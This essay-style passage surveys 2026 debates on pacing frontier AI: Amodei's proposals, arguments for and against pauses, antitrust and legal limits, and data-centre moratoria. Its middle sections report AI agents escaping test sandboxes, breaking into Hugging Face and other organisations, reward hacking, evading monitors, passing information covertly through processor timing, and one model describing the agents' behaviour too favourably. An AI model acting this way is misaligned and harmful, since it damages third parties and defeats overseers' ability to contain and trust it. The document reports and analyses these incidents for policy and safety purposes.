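2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
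3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wants companies to take long enough to align and safeguard each model, and he wants outsiders to confirm that they have. He says this pacing does not mean halting training. He believes that delaying critical levels of capability by "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used that time well.

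Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk replied "Dario is right". Neither man endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). That measure is much weaker, because delaying release would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

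The American and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, were less welcoming. President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In China the Global Times, a tabloid belonging to the Communist Party's main newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. That reading was easy to reach because Amodei, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, had combined his appeal with support for tighter limits on the advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy. Washington and Beijing did set up a hotline for AI incidents that autumn, but it does not commit either side to slow down.

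On 30 November Amodei published a sequel with a proposal for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out his five principles in some detail:

- Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they released it.
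- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
- An agency would set capability thresholds that no model could pass without matching improvements in safety. Amodei proposes no values for them.

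Anthropic also delayed its own next model. Representative Greg Casar responded that slowing down was not enough and that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

### What extra time could buy

Joe Carlsmith had worked out the argument for slowing down six months before Amodei's essay. He works at Anthropic, although he writes for himself, so the two men's agreement counts for less than it would between strangers. Carlsmith distinguishes three things that a society needs in order to develop advanced AI safely:

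- *Safety progress* is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely.
- *Risk evaluation* is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given kind of development involves.
- *Capability restraint* is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

Restraint has to be combined with safety research and risk evaluation. Suppose researchers need two years to learn how to control the next generation of models, but companies will build it in one. Restraint can give researchers the extra year, but they still have to do the work, and somebody has to be able to tell that they need more time. Without risk evaluation, a society wouldn't know when to slow down or when it could safely speed up again.

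Amodei's plan matches this scheme fairly well. Embedded evaluators would improve risk evaluation, and the limits agreed between companies and governments would provide restraint. Safety progress would come from how companies used the time, which Amodei wants them to spend on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), longer testing, and running their operations more carefully.

Carlsmith particularly stresses having the option to slow down, which he compares to building brakes. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" asked for much the same thing. This option is easier to defend than an immediate halt, because someone who thinks today's models are safe enough can still want a way to stop later ones. But a government that had the tools to slow down might still refuse to use them.

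### How a pause could lose the time it gains

The argument assumes that delaying capabilities gives safety researchers more useful time. A delay could fail to do so in at least three ways.

One risk of a pause is overhang, a buildup of computing power that companies could use all at once when the pause ended. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause in 2023, pointed out that most proposals stop training but let chip development continue. She assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every two and a half years, making it 16 times greater after ten years. Capabilities might then jump when training resumed, and researchers would miss the intermediate models that could have shown them what was going wrong.

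Her figures are for very long pauses. On the same assumption, a dollar buys only about 15% more computing power after six months and 32% more after a year. The overhang would be larger than that because companies would also keep buying chips and developing new ideas. But a company that expected a long halt would have less reason to buy chips, and a government could lift the restrictions in stages. Belrose doubted that any government would manage a careful exit, because the timing would become a political fight. Pacing of the kind Amodei proposes should create less of an overhang, because companies would keep training models and using their new chips.

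Belrose also argued that safety researchers need the newest models. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, they had no general-purpose system to experiment on and spent their time on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments, much of which has aged badly. She expected a pause to bring back similar conditions.

Amodei accepts much of this about the past. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models could not yet act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception. Slowing down to study them, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But he thinks today's models are a "gold mine" of information about what can go wrong.

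However, someone in 2029 could say the same about 2026. Still, a newer model is worth waiting for only if researchers have nearly finished learning from current models, and the incidents of 2026 suggest they haven't. The case for slowing down is therefore considerably stronger now than when Belrose wrote, even on her own view of how research works.

Another difficulty is that safety and capability research overlap. The training methods that made chatbots less harmful also made them more useful, and Belrose concluded that the two kinds of research may be almost inseparable. A complete stop would hold back some safety work, while a pause that exempted it would need someone to decide what qualified. Carlsmith sees this as one of the hardest parts of designing restraint, because forbidding everything is easier than exempting the research that the delay is meant to allow.

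The remaining objection is that a ban on large training runs would leave developers free to improve existing models through post-training, better tools and more computing power for each answer. For example, they can have a model draft several solutions and compare them. Better methods also let developers get more out of every chip that escapes the restrictions, and Carlsmith regards algorithmic research as much harder to monitor than chips.

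In the second essay, Amodei proposes restricting what a model can do, regardless of how it was developed. He prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power, and his waiting period applies to the use of a finished model. This approach fits the problem better than the 2023 letter, which applied to systems "more powerful than GPT-4" without saying how to measure power. But it makes the policy depend on tests, which a model may recognise and which can miss abilities that appear only when the model is connected to the right tools.

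### An illustration with made-up numbers

A simple calculation shows how much these losses matter. Suppose that every developer pauses for *P* months. During the pause, safety researchers work at a fraction *p* of their normal productivity, because they lack newer models or cannot run some experiments. After the pause, faster progress cancels a fraction *c* of the delay. The gain in safety work is then

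*P* × (*p* − *c*) months.

Suppose a dangerous model would arrive in 36 months without a pause. Developers pause for 12 months, but an overhang later offsets 40% of that delay, or 4.8 months, so the model arrives after 43.2 months. If researchers work at half their normal productivity during the pause, they complete 6 months' worth of work during it and 31.2 months' worth afterwards. The total is 37.2 months' worth, 1.2 more than without a pause. If their productivity falls to 30%, the total is 34.8 months' worth, or 1.2 less. In that case, they are less prepared for the model even though it arrives 7.2 months later.

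The gain from a 12-month pause, in months of safety work, varies as follows.

| Productivity during the pause | 20% of the delay lost | 40% lost | 60% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | −1.2 | −3.6 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| 80% | 7.2 | 4.8 | 2.4 |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *p* or *c* for an AI pause because no industry-wide pause has taken place. The formula still applies to Amodei's "extra year or two", which refers to a delay in capabilities. If *c* is 0.4, a net delay of one year would take a 20-month pause, and researchers who kept 80% of their productivity would gain only 8 months of safety work from it.

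The formula leaves out several factors. It counts every month of safety work equally, although a month spent on models close to the dangerous level may teach researchers more than work on earlier ones. It treats *c* as fixed, although the share lost might grow as chips accumulate during a long pause. Capability gains during the pause would have the same effect as a higher *c*. However, *p* could rise above 1 if companies moved staff and computing power from building models to safety research, and a pause of modest length might then gain a lot.

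It also leaves out everything except research. A government could use the time to pass a law or train inspectors, which could make the delay worthwhile even if *p* were zero. The delay would also hurt patients who need drugs that AI might help discover. The largest flaw is probably the assumption that every developer pauses, since a rival who kept going would determine when the dangerous model arrived.

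### Slowing down alone or together

A company with a lead over its rivals can slow down alone for as long as the lead lasts, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". A company could also drop out of the race and keep publishing safety research, but the remaining companies would go on creating the danger. Employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" acknowledged that no single laboratory was in a position to slow down by itself. Axios described their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did.

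Carlsmith thinks this may be too pessimistic. He imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, the chance of human extinction is 50%. If the rival does, it is 60%, and the rival runs the world if people survive. When you expect the rival to rush, you should rush too. But suppose the chance falls to 10% if neither country rushes. If you expect the rival to hold back, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk, and few leaders would think winning was worth that.

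The outcome then depends on what each side expects of the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts but may each be tempted to chase a hare. Predictions can be self-fulfilling in such a game, because a government that announces that its rival will certainly cheat gives both sides a reason to race.

The numbers are invented, and Carlsmith says the incentives could easily be worse. A player who does not believe in the danger will rush regardless, and Trump's reply to Amodei sounds like it came from such a player. Companies may also be closer to a prisoner's dilemma than countries are, because a company that releases a better model gets new customers within weeks, while the harm from a catastrophe would fall on everyone. That is a reason for governments to make the rules, and Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic regulation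 than about international agreements.

### Who could order a slowdown, or agree to one

In Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* (2023), John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law, found no US federal or state body with clear legal authority to impose a moratorium. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, exists partly to protect competition, and it would be telling competitors to stop and later restart in lockstep. Congress has wider powers, but he expected an immediate court challenge there too. He thought there was a good argument, untested in court, that the First Amendment protects a company's right to train a model on lawfully obtained data.

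Villasenor also doubted that officials could enforce a moratorium. They would have to rely on companies to report on themselves, and without a whistleblower they would rarely catch a violation, because data and computing power are easy to obtain and have countless legitimate uses. He also objected that after six months some people would want to extend the moratorium, others would want to lift or replace it, and companies would be unable to plan.

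The lack of authority is a good objection to an immediate moratorium declared by an agency, but a weaker one to a new law, which Amodei was asking for by late 2026. Carlsmith argues that solving coordination problems between private companies is one of the basic functions of a state. He would make it illegal to proceed with dangerous AI development until a neutral third party had certified that it met clear safety standards. He compares the evidence required with what regulators already demand for nuclear power and commercial aircraft.

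The outlook for enforcement has also changed since 2023. Computing power is generally easy to obtain, but the largest training runs need enormous numbers of specialised chips from a narrow supply chain that governments could control.

Antitrust law makes it risky for companies to slow down together without government help. US law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between rivals to hold back better products closely resembles one. Good intentions might not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, and said that such arguments should be made to Congress. Amodei calls some of the coordination he wants "legally challenging" and says it will need government support.

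A company can avoid the legal risk of an agreement with other companies by acting alone, as Anthropic did when it invited evaluators in. A law that bound each company separately would also make an agreement unnecessary. But Amodei thinks laws may come too slowly and wants companies to set standards together in the meantime. Shared methods for testing models would probably be fairly safe legally, but a shared limit on how fast to improve models, which is what would slow development, would be much riskier.

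### Companies and their own examiners

Gabriela Ramos's complaint that the industry would design and supervise its own slowdown applies most directly to the embedded evaluators. Amodei partly agrees. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but he admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He proposes the evaluators as the remedy and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

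Dave Karpf, a political communication scholar, thinks the comparison with bank supervision leaves out the government's power to impose serious penalties. In his newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that supervisors have an effect only because of this power.

The arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October shows more clearly what the promise meant in practice. Six METR employees received company equipment, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks and incidents, but it can require narrowly defined deletions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing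 the deleted material.

Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could say because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

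Independence is harder to judge. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it for money or operations. Anthropic admits that the parallel with banking is imperfect. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who examines them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners with rotating staff, and that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. Even keeping up with the company's internal documents would take most of their time. John Strand, who owns another security company, was much more positive and called the announcement exactly the sort of oversight people had been asking for.

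The evaluators have changed what evidence is available more than who has authority. METR can now see material that Anthropic would once have summarised for it, and can publicly dispute the company's account, which outsiders could not easily do before. But it cannot fine Anthropic or stop a training run. In Bovens's terms, there is information and some debate, but the only consequences are to the company's reputation.

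The proposals in Amodei's second essay would partly fix this. He says that nobody should rely on self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he wants regulators to be able to block dangerous models. He also opposes any federal law that would stop states from setting stricter rules or shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but worries, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that the required risk reports would be easy to game. He notes that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework to satisfy a California law and another as its own working policy.

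### The commercial motive

When Amodei called for restraint, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that the company was winning the AI race, had just had two profitable quarters and was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Some readers suspected that Amodei's essay was marketing for the share sale.

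A slowdown could help a company in the lead by giving rivals less chance to overtake it. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without giving up their commercial advantage. He probably means this as reassurance, but it also describes a benefit to Anthropic. Investors did not seem troubled by his second essay. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the essay appeared, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

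Amodei could have a commercial motive and still be right about the danger. His proposed law would cover only frontier companies, which counts against the suspicion that he wants to burden small competitors, and regulators could use it to block Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's. Altman, whose company had the most to lose from a freeze that left Anthropic ahead, supported the general idea. The commercial motive matters more for details such as where to set a capability threshold or when a model is safe enough to proceed. A company with shareholders will find it easier to support a general slowdown than a threshold that stops its next product, and Amodei has not yet said where the thresholds should be.

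## The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic imposed on themselves in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work without being ordered to, for days or weeks at a time, after their models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Even these short pauses are useful evidence, because there had been almost no real AI pauses to study. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies themselves.

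### The break-ins

The attack on Hugging Face began during a routine test. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that restrict its commercial models because it wanted to know everything the models could do. A sandbox (a closed computing environment) was supposed to keep the models off the internet.

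Agents reached the internet on 8 July, according to OpenAI's August technical report on the incident. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tasks, found login credentials that its users had left exposed online, and broke into the company's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's invitation and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the agents also got into four other services.

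The agents seem to have been cheating. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The longer OpenAI let an agent work on a task, the more likely the agent was to start probing the sandbox.

OpenAI had missed several chances to stop the agents. In May, agents in training began using an internal software store as a message board to leave notes for one another, and some reached the internet. An internal team noticed around that time. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. The critical review *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* focuses on this decision and on the failure to tell anyone more senior.

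On 4 July, the agents used the software store so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI took it offline, closed the escape routes it had found and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents found another way out within about a day.

That short halt in early July shows how a condition for ending a pause can fail. OpenAI had met a clear and checkable condition, which was that agents could no longer get out by the known route. But the agents were good at finding new routes, and the people in charge did not yet understand that this was the problem.

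Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI acknowledged its role five days later.

Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents. A misconfiguration had left an outside tester's environment connected to the internet, although the models had been told it was not. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that one model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

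According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute had a similar experience, recording 19 unsanctioned actions in tests where it had deliberately allowed internet access. Most were by Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What stopped, and what had to change first

Before the broader pauses, OpenAI shut down the activity behind the attack. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym and stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage.

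| Work that stopped | What carried on | How long | What changed before work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Customer products; research tasks that OpenAI had individually cleared | Two weeks, over by 18 August | Stronger sandboxes and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Until 28 August | Stricter safety and security requirements for the training environment |
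| Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Internal cyber evaluations, after a brief stop of their own | Over by 31 August | New rules for outside testers |
| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Other reinforcement learning | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August | Automatic blocking of escape attempts; manual review for some environments |
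| OpenAI: training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | Tests of the new defences | 20 September to 1 October | No live internet access; repairs to flaws that the tests found |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the first two. The company put code written by models into more isolated environments and added network barriers, so that breaking one would not be enough to reach the internet. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitors look at a model's internal activity, its actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). After a serious alert, staff are now expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, whereas in June a test continued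 unless the people on call had a reason to stop it.

This monitoring is expensive. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

OpenAI separately restricted work on Astra, the model it was preparing to release. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework, and paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Much of that work was still paused on 18 August. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into the new secure environments first, so the pause at least partly favoured the work it was meant to make time for.

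The condition for restarting the largest run is less clear. On 18 August, OpenAI said the run would wait while the company validated its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, says the run restarted on 28 August once new safety and security requirements were in place. It also reports encouraging alignment tests on Astra, but it doesn't say that the restart depended on them or what result would have been good enough.

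Anthropic was more specific about its terms for outside testers. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it asks them to check before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision. They should also confirm that every task is solvable, state in the prompt which systems are off limits, and watch the model as it works. Most of this is ordinary good practice, and the company's own account suggests it would have prevented much of the trouble. Anthropic admits it had largely relied on a single layer of defence.

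Anthropic's other pause affected reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards. The company built monitoring software that blocks attempts to break out of a task and alerts a human. The version used in training needed extra care, because a model that loses rewards whenever the software detects an attempt may learn to evade detection.

OpenAI's September pause was wider than its August one. Less than four weeks after the largest run restarted, a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI then set teams of its own AI agents to attack the defences, and they escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws the agents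 had used and said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

Training resumed on 1 October under a much stricter rule. Frontier models now train offline and practise browsing on stored copies of web pages, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. This is a better exit condition than the one from early July because it does not require OpenAI to have found every route out of a connected environment. It still requires the barriers around the offline environment to hold, and in one of OpenAI's tests, agents in separate environments passed information to each other through tiny differences in processor timing, without any network connection.

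### Why a check at release would have come too late

All these incidents happened during training or testing. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so a rule requiring approval before release would not have applied to it.

The harm also came from the kind of test that pre-release screening relies on. To find out the worst a model can do, testers have to remove its safeguards, give it difficult goals and run it thousands of times. Anthropic observes that cyber evaluations reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, which makes break-ins unusually likely. If a government required more of these tests without also requiring secure places to run them, it could increase the danger.

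OpenAI replies that customers never faced the same risk. When it later ran the tests with the software and instructions that surround its commercial models, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Both claims are plausible, but they show how well the safeguards work when applied, and in July nobody had applied them to the research models. Uber's engineers had similarly switched off a working emergency brake.

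### Containment and alignment

The companies clearly did useful safety engineering during these months. OpenAI has sandboxes and monitors it lacked in June, and its agents found real flaws for it to repair, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Some of this would have happened without a pause, since any company whose models had hacked a third party would improve its security. But the pauses kept models out of the old environments while engineers built new ones. They also gave researchers a strong reason to help, because work could not restart until it met the new requirements. Biologists had a similar incentive to finish developing weakened bacteria in the 1970s.

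There is some evidence that the new monitoring worked. OpenAI itself found and contained the problem in September, whereas in July the victim noticed first.

There is less evidence on alignment. The underlying fault was reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn a reward without doing the task as intended. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that this behaviour had increased while it trained the model behind the attack. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward, which taught it to behave similarly again.

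OpenAI's best evidence of improvement comes from a test modelled on the July incident. OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did. The difference is large, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, and Astra might have recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI also attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, so the summer pause can explain only part of the improvement.

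Later events were less encouraging. The September incident involved another OpenAI model, and the company then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. In October, OpenAI gave the current state of alignment research as one reason its frontier models would train offline. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, likewise plans sensibly for models that may misbehave, relying on sandboxes during research and introducing alignment testing at internal deployment.

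An earlier and less publicised halt at Anthropic did more to address the cause. By the spring of 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to the environments for its main models for about a month, rebuilt the system and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. It flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

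Anthropic later tested whether such flaws matter by training a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating, then putting it into simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. The same model before this training, and several of the company's public models, behaved much better.

This experiment is good evidence that bad training tasks can produce the dangerous behaviour, and it makes the April freeze look worthwhile. The evidence that the freeze solved the problem is weaker, because Anthropic ran the experiment itself, another language model simulated the outside world, and Anthropic's production models did break into three real organisations. Anthropic thinks flaws remaining in the training tasks may have contributed to the break-ins. Some flaws had got past its detectors, and human reviewers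 had wrongly dismissed some warnings.

It also suspects that the models explained away signs that they were on the real internet, and that they were willing to do harm to finish a task. On 31 August it was still investigating how much each of these mattered.

News reports can make the summer pause look more productive than it was. Anthropic's post describes the transfer of 150 product engineers to security as part of an effort that began in April, and most teams had met their targets by early summer. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the transfer as a new step.

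### Who decided, and who could check

The companies themselves decided when to pause and resume. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff, which makes recommendations to its leaders, and a safety committee drawn from the board of its foundation. Both are part of the organisation they oversee. In its technical report, OpenAI promises to clarify who may pause or end work after a misalignment incident, which suggests that this had been unclear.

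Outsiders learned a good deal about the attack. METR and Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* in August, and LessWrong readers praised them for investigating but objected to OpenAI's terms. The investigators had seven questions to answer and could study only the week of 7 to 13 July. They could not run the model responsible for most of the activity. They initially had two days on site, although OpenAI invited them back twice. They could not read all the material in that time, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6, which had taken part in the attack, and found that it sometimes described the agents' behaviour too favourably.

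I think one reader was too harsh in arguing that a report the company could redact should not count as independent, since the investigators disclosed these limits and published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. But their future access depends on the company's goodwill, and OpenAI had asked them to explain the attack, not to decide whether training could safely restart.

OpenAI restarted training in October with little outside confirmation. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had also told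 more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Outsiders could question the company but could not prevent it from resuming training.

Written commitments did not fill this gap. The 2025 assessment of developers' safety frameworks also found their clauses on pausing vague, and the companies generally did not name a level of capability at which they would stop development. OpenAI's framework had some effect in August, when the company set stricter rules for internal work because Astra might have reached the critical level. But OpenAI said then that it needed an approach beyond the current framework.

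Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with one under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies on published risk reports and on Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy.

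Slowing down alone is difficult, which is a reasonable argument for the change. But a leading company can nearly always claim that its lead is too small, and the exception applies just when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

The two companies used this freedom differently. On 14 August, Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards it described. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it had slowed down, and Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety and alignment. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) treated this as a reversal of roles. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training that summer, however, so the contrast was smaller than it looked. Anthropic explained that a company can put safety ahead of speed in its own decisions,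 but that pacing the whole field requires industry and government to coordinate.

The pauses show that a frontier company will stop valuable work without being ordered to, at least for a few weeks after a public embarrassment. Axios warned in August that a temporary pause might not be enough, and OpenAI's second incident soon confirmed this. One of the LessWrong readers wanted the law to require outside investigations of serious AI incidents, with access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board after a plane crash. An investigator with that access could have checked OpenAI's repairs without an invitation, but somebody would still have needed the authority to delay the restart if the repairs were inadequate.

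## Moratoria on building data centres

OpenAI and Anthropic could stop and restart training as they liked in 2026 because no law required them to do either. They have less freedom to build new data centres, which need land, permits and a grid connection, and public authorities can refuse at several points. That made data centres an obvious target for American politicians who wanted to slow AI down, and for many more who mainly wanted lower electricity bills.

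### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the most ambitious of these measures on 25 March 2026. Their bill would stop AI data centre construction nationwide until Congress passed laws on a long list of subjects. Its stated aim is to slow AI development so that democracy can catch up (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

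The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined. It also covers any site with a peak load above 20 megawatts that either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid. AI chips draw a lot of power in a small space and get too hot for ordinary air cooling, so high rack power and liquid cooling are physical signs of AI work. Adjoining sites under the same control count as one, so a company cannot avoid the moratorium by dividing a campus into small buildings.

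Writing in Asterisk, the policy advocate Nat Purser says she thinks the definition is far too broad. Ordinary cloud and business data centres can have the same features, she points out, and AI made up only about a quarter of data centre workloads in 2025. She is right that the bill could stop a bank's new data centre. But a narrower definition would be easier to evade, because it is easier for an inspector to measure a rack's power supply than to find out what its owner plans to run on it.

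As well as banning new projects, the bill would not allow construction that has already begun to "proceed" or companies to upgrade existing sites. It doesn't define upgrading. If upgrading includes replacing old chips with new ones, the bill would come close to freezing the country's AI hardware. If it covers only buildings and power supplies, companies could keep installing faster chips.

Before the halt could end, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that ensure the following.

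| Condition | What it addresses |
|---|---|
| The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or the future of humanity | Governance risk; technical risk only if the reviewers have tests that work |
| Policies prevent AI from displacing workers | Governance risk, loosely understood |
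| The public shares in the wealth of AI companies | Governance risk, loosely understood |
| New data centres do not raise consumers' electricity or utility bills | Local harm |
| New data centres do not worsen climate change or damage the environment | Mostly local harm, although climate change is global |
| Affected communities can approve or reject new data centres | Local harm, by changing who decides about buildings |
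| New data centres receive no government subsidy | Local harm at most; chiefly a question of public spending |
| New data centres create union jobs with strong labour standards | Local harm at most; chiefly labour policy |

Only the first condition concerns how AI models behave. It would change who decides on a release, since a company would need federal approval before selling a product. But none of the eight conditions requires anyone to know how to contain an AI agent or how to test one that recognises the test. Congress could meet the first condition by creating an agency with poor tests.

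The new law would also have to say expressly that the moratorium was over. A later Congress can repeal an earlier one's act, so it could lift the halt without meeting any of the conditions. The conditions are therefore more a political commitment than a legal one. The bill's main legal effect would be to reverse the default. Building now continues unless Congress acts, but under the bill it would remain halted until Congress passed a new law, with either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

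The bill would also require the Commerce Department to ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres, or for large-scale AI training and use, to any country without laws comparable to those on the list. The ban would start as soon as the bill became law, when the United States itself would still lack such laws. Few if any allies would qualify, because their laws would have to be comparable on job losses, community consent and union labour as well as AI safety. Purser objects that this would use America's influence over the chip supply, which she thinks is slowly eroding, for domestic priorities that have little to do with AI risk.

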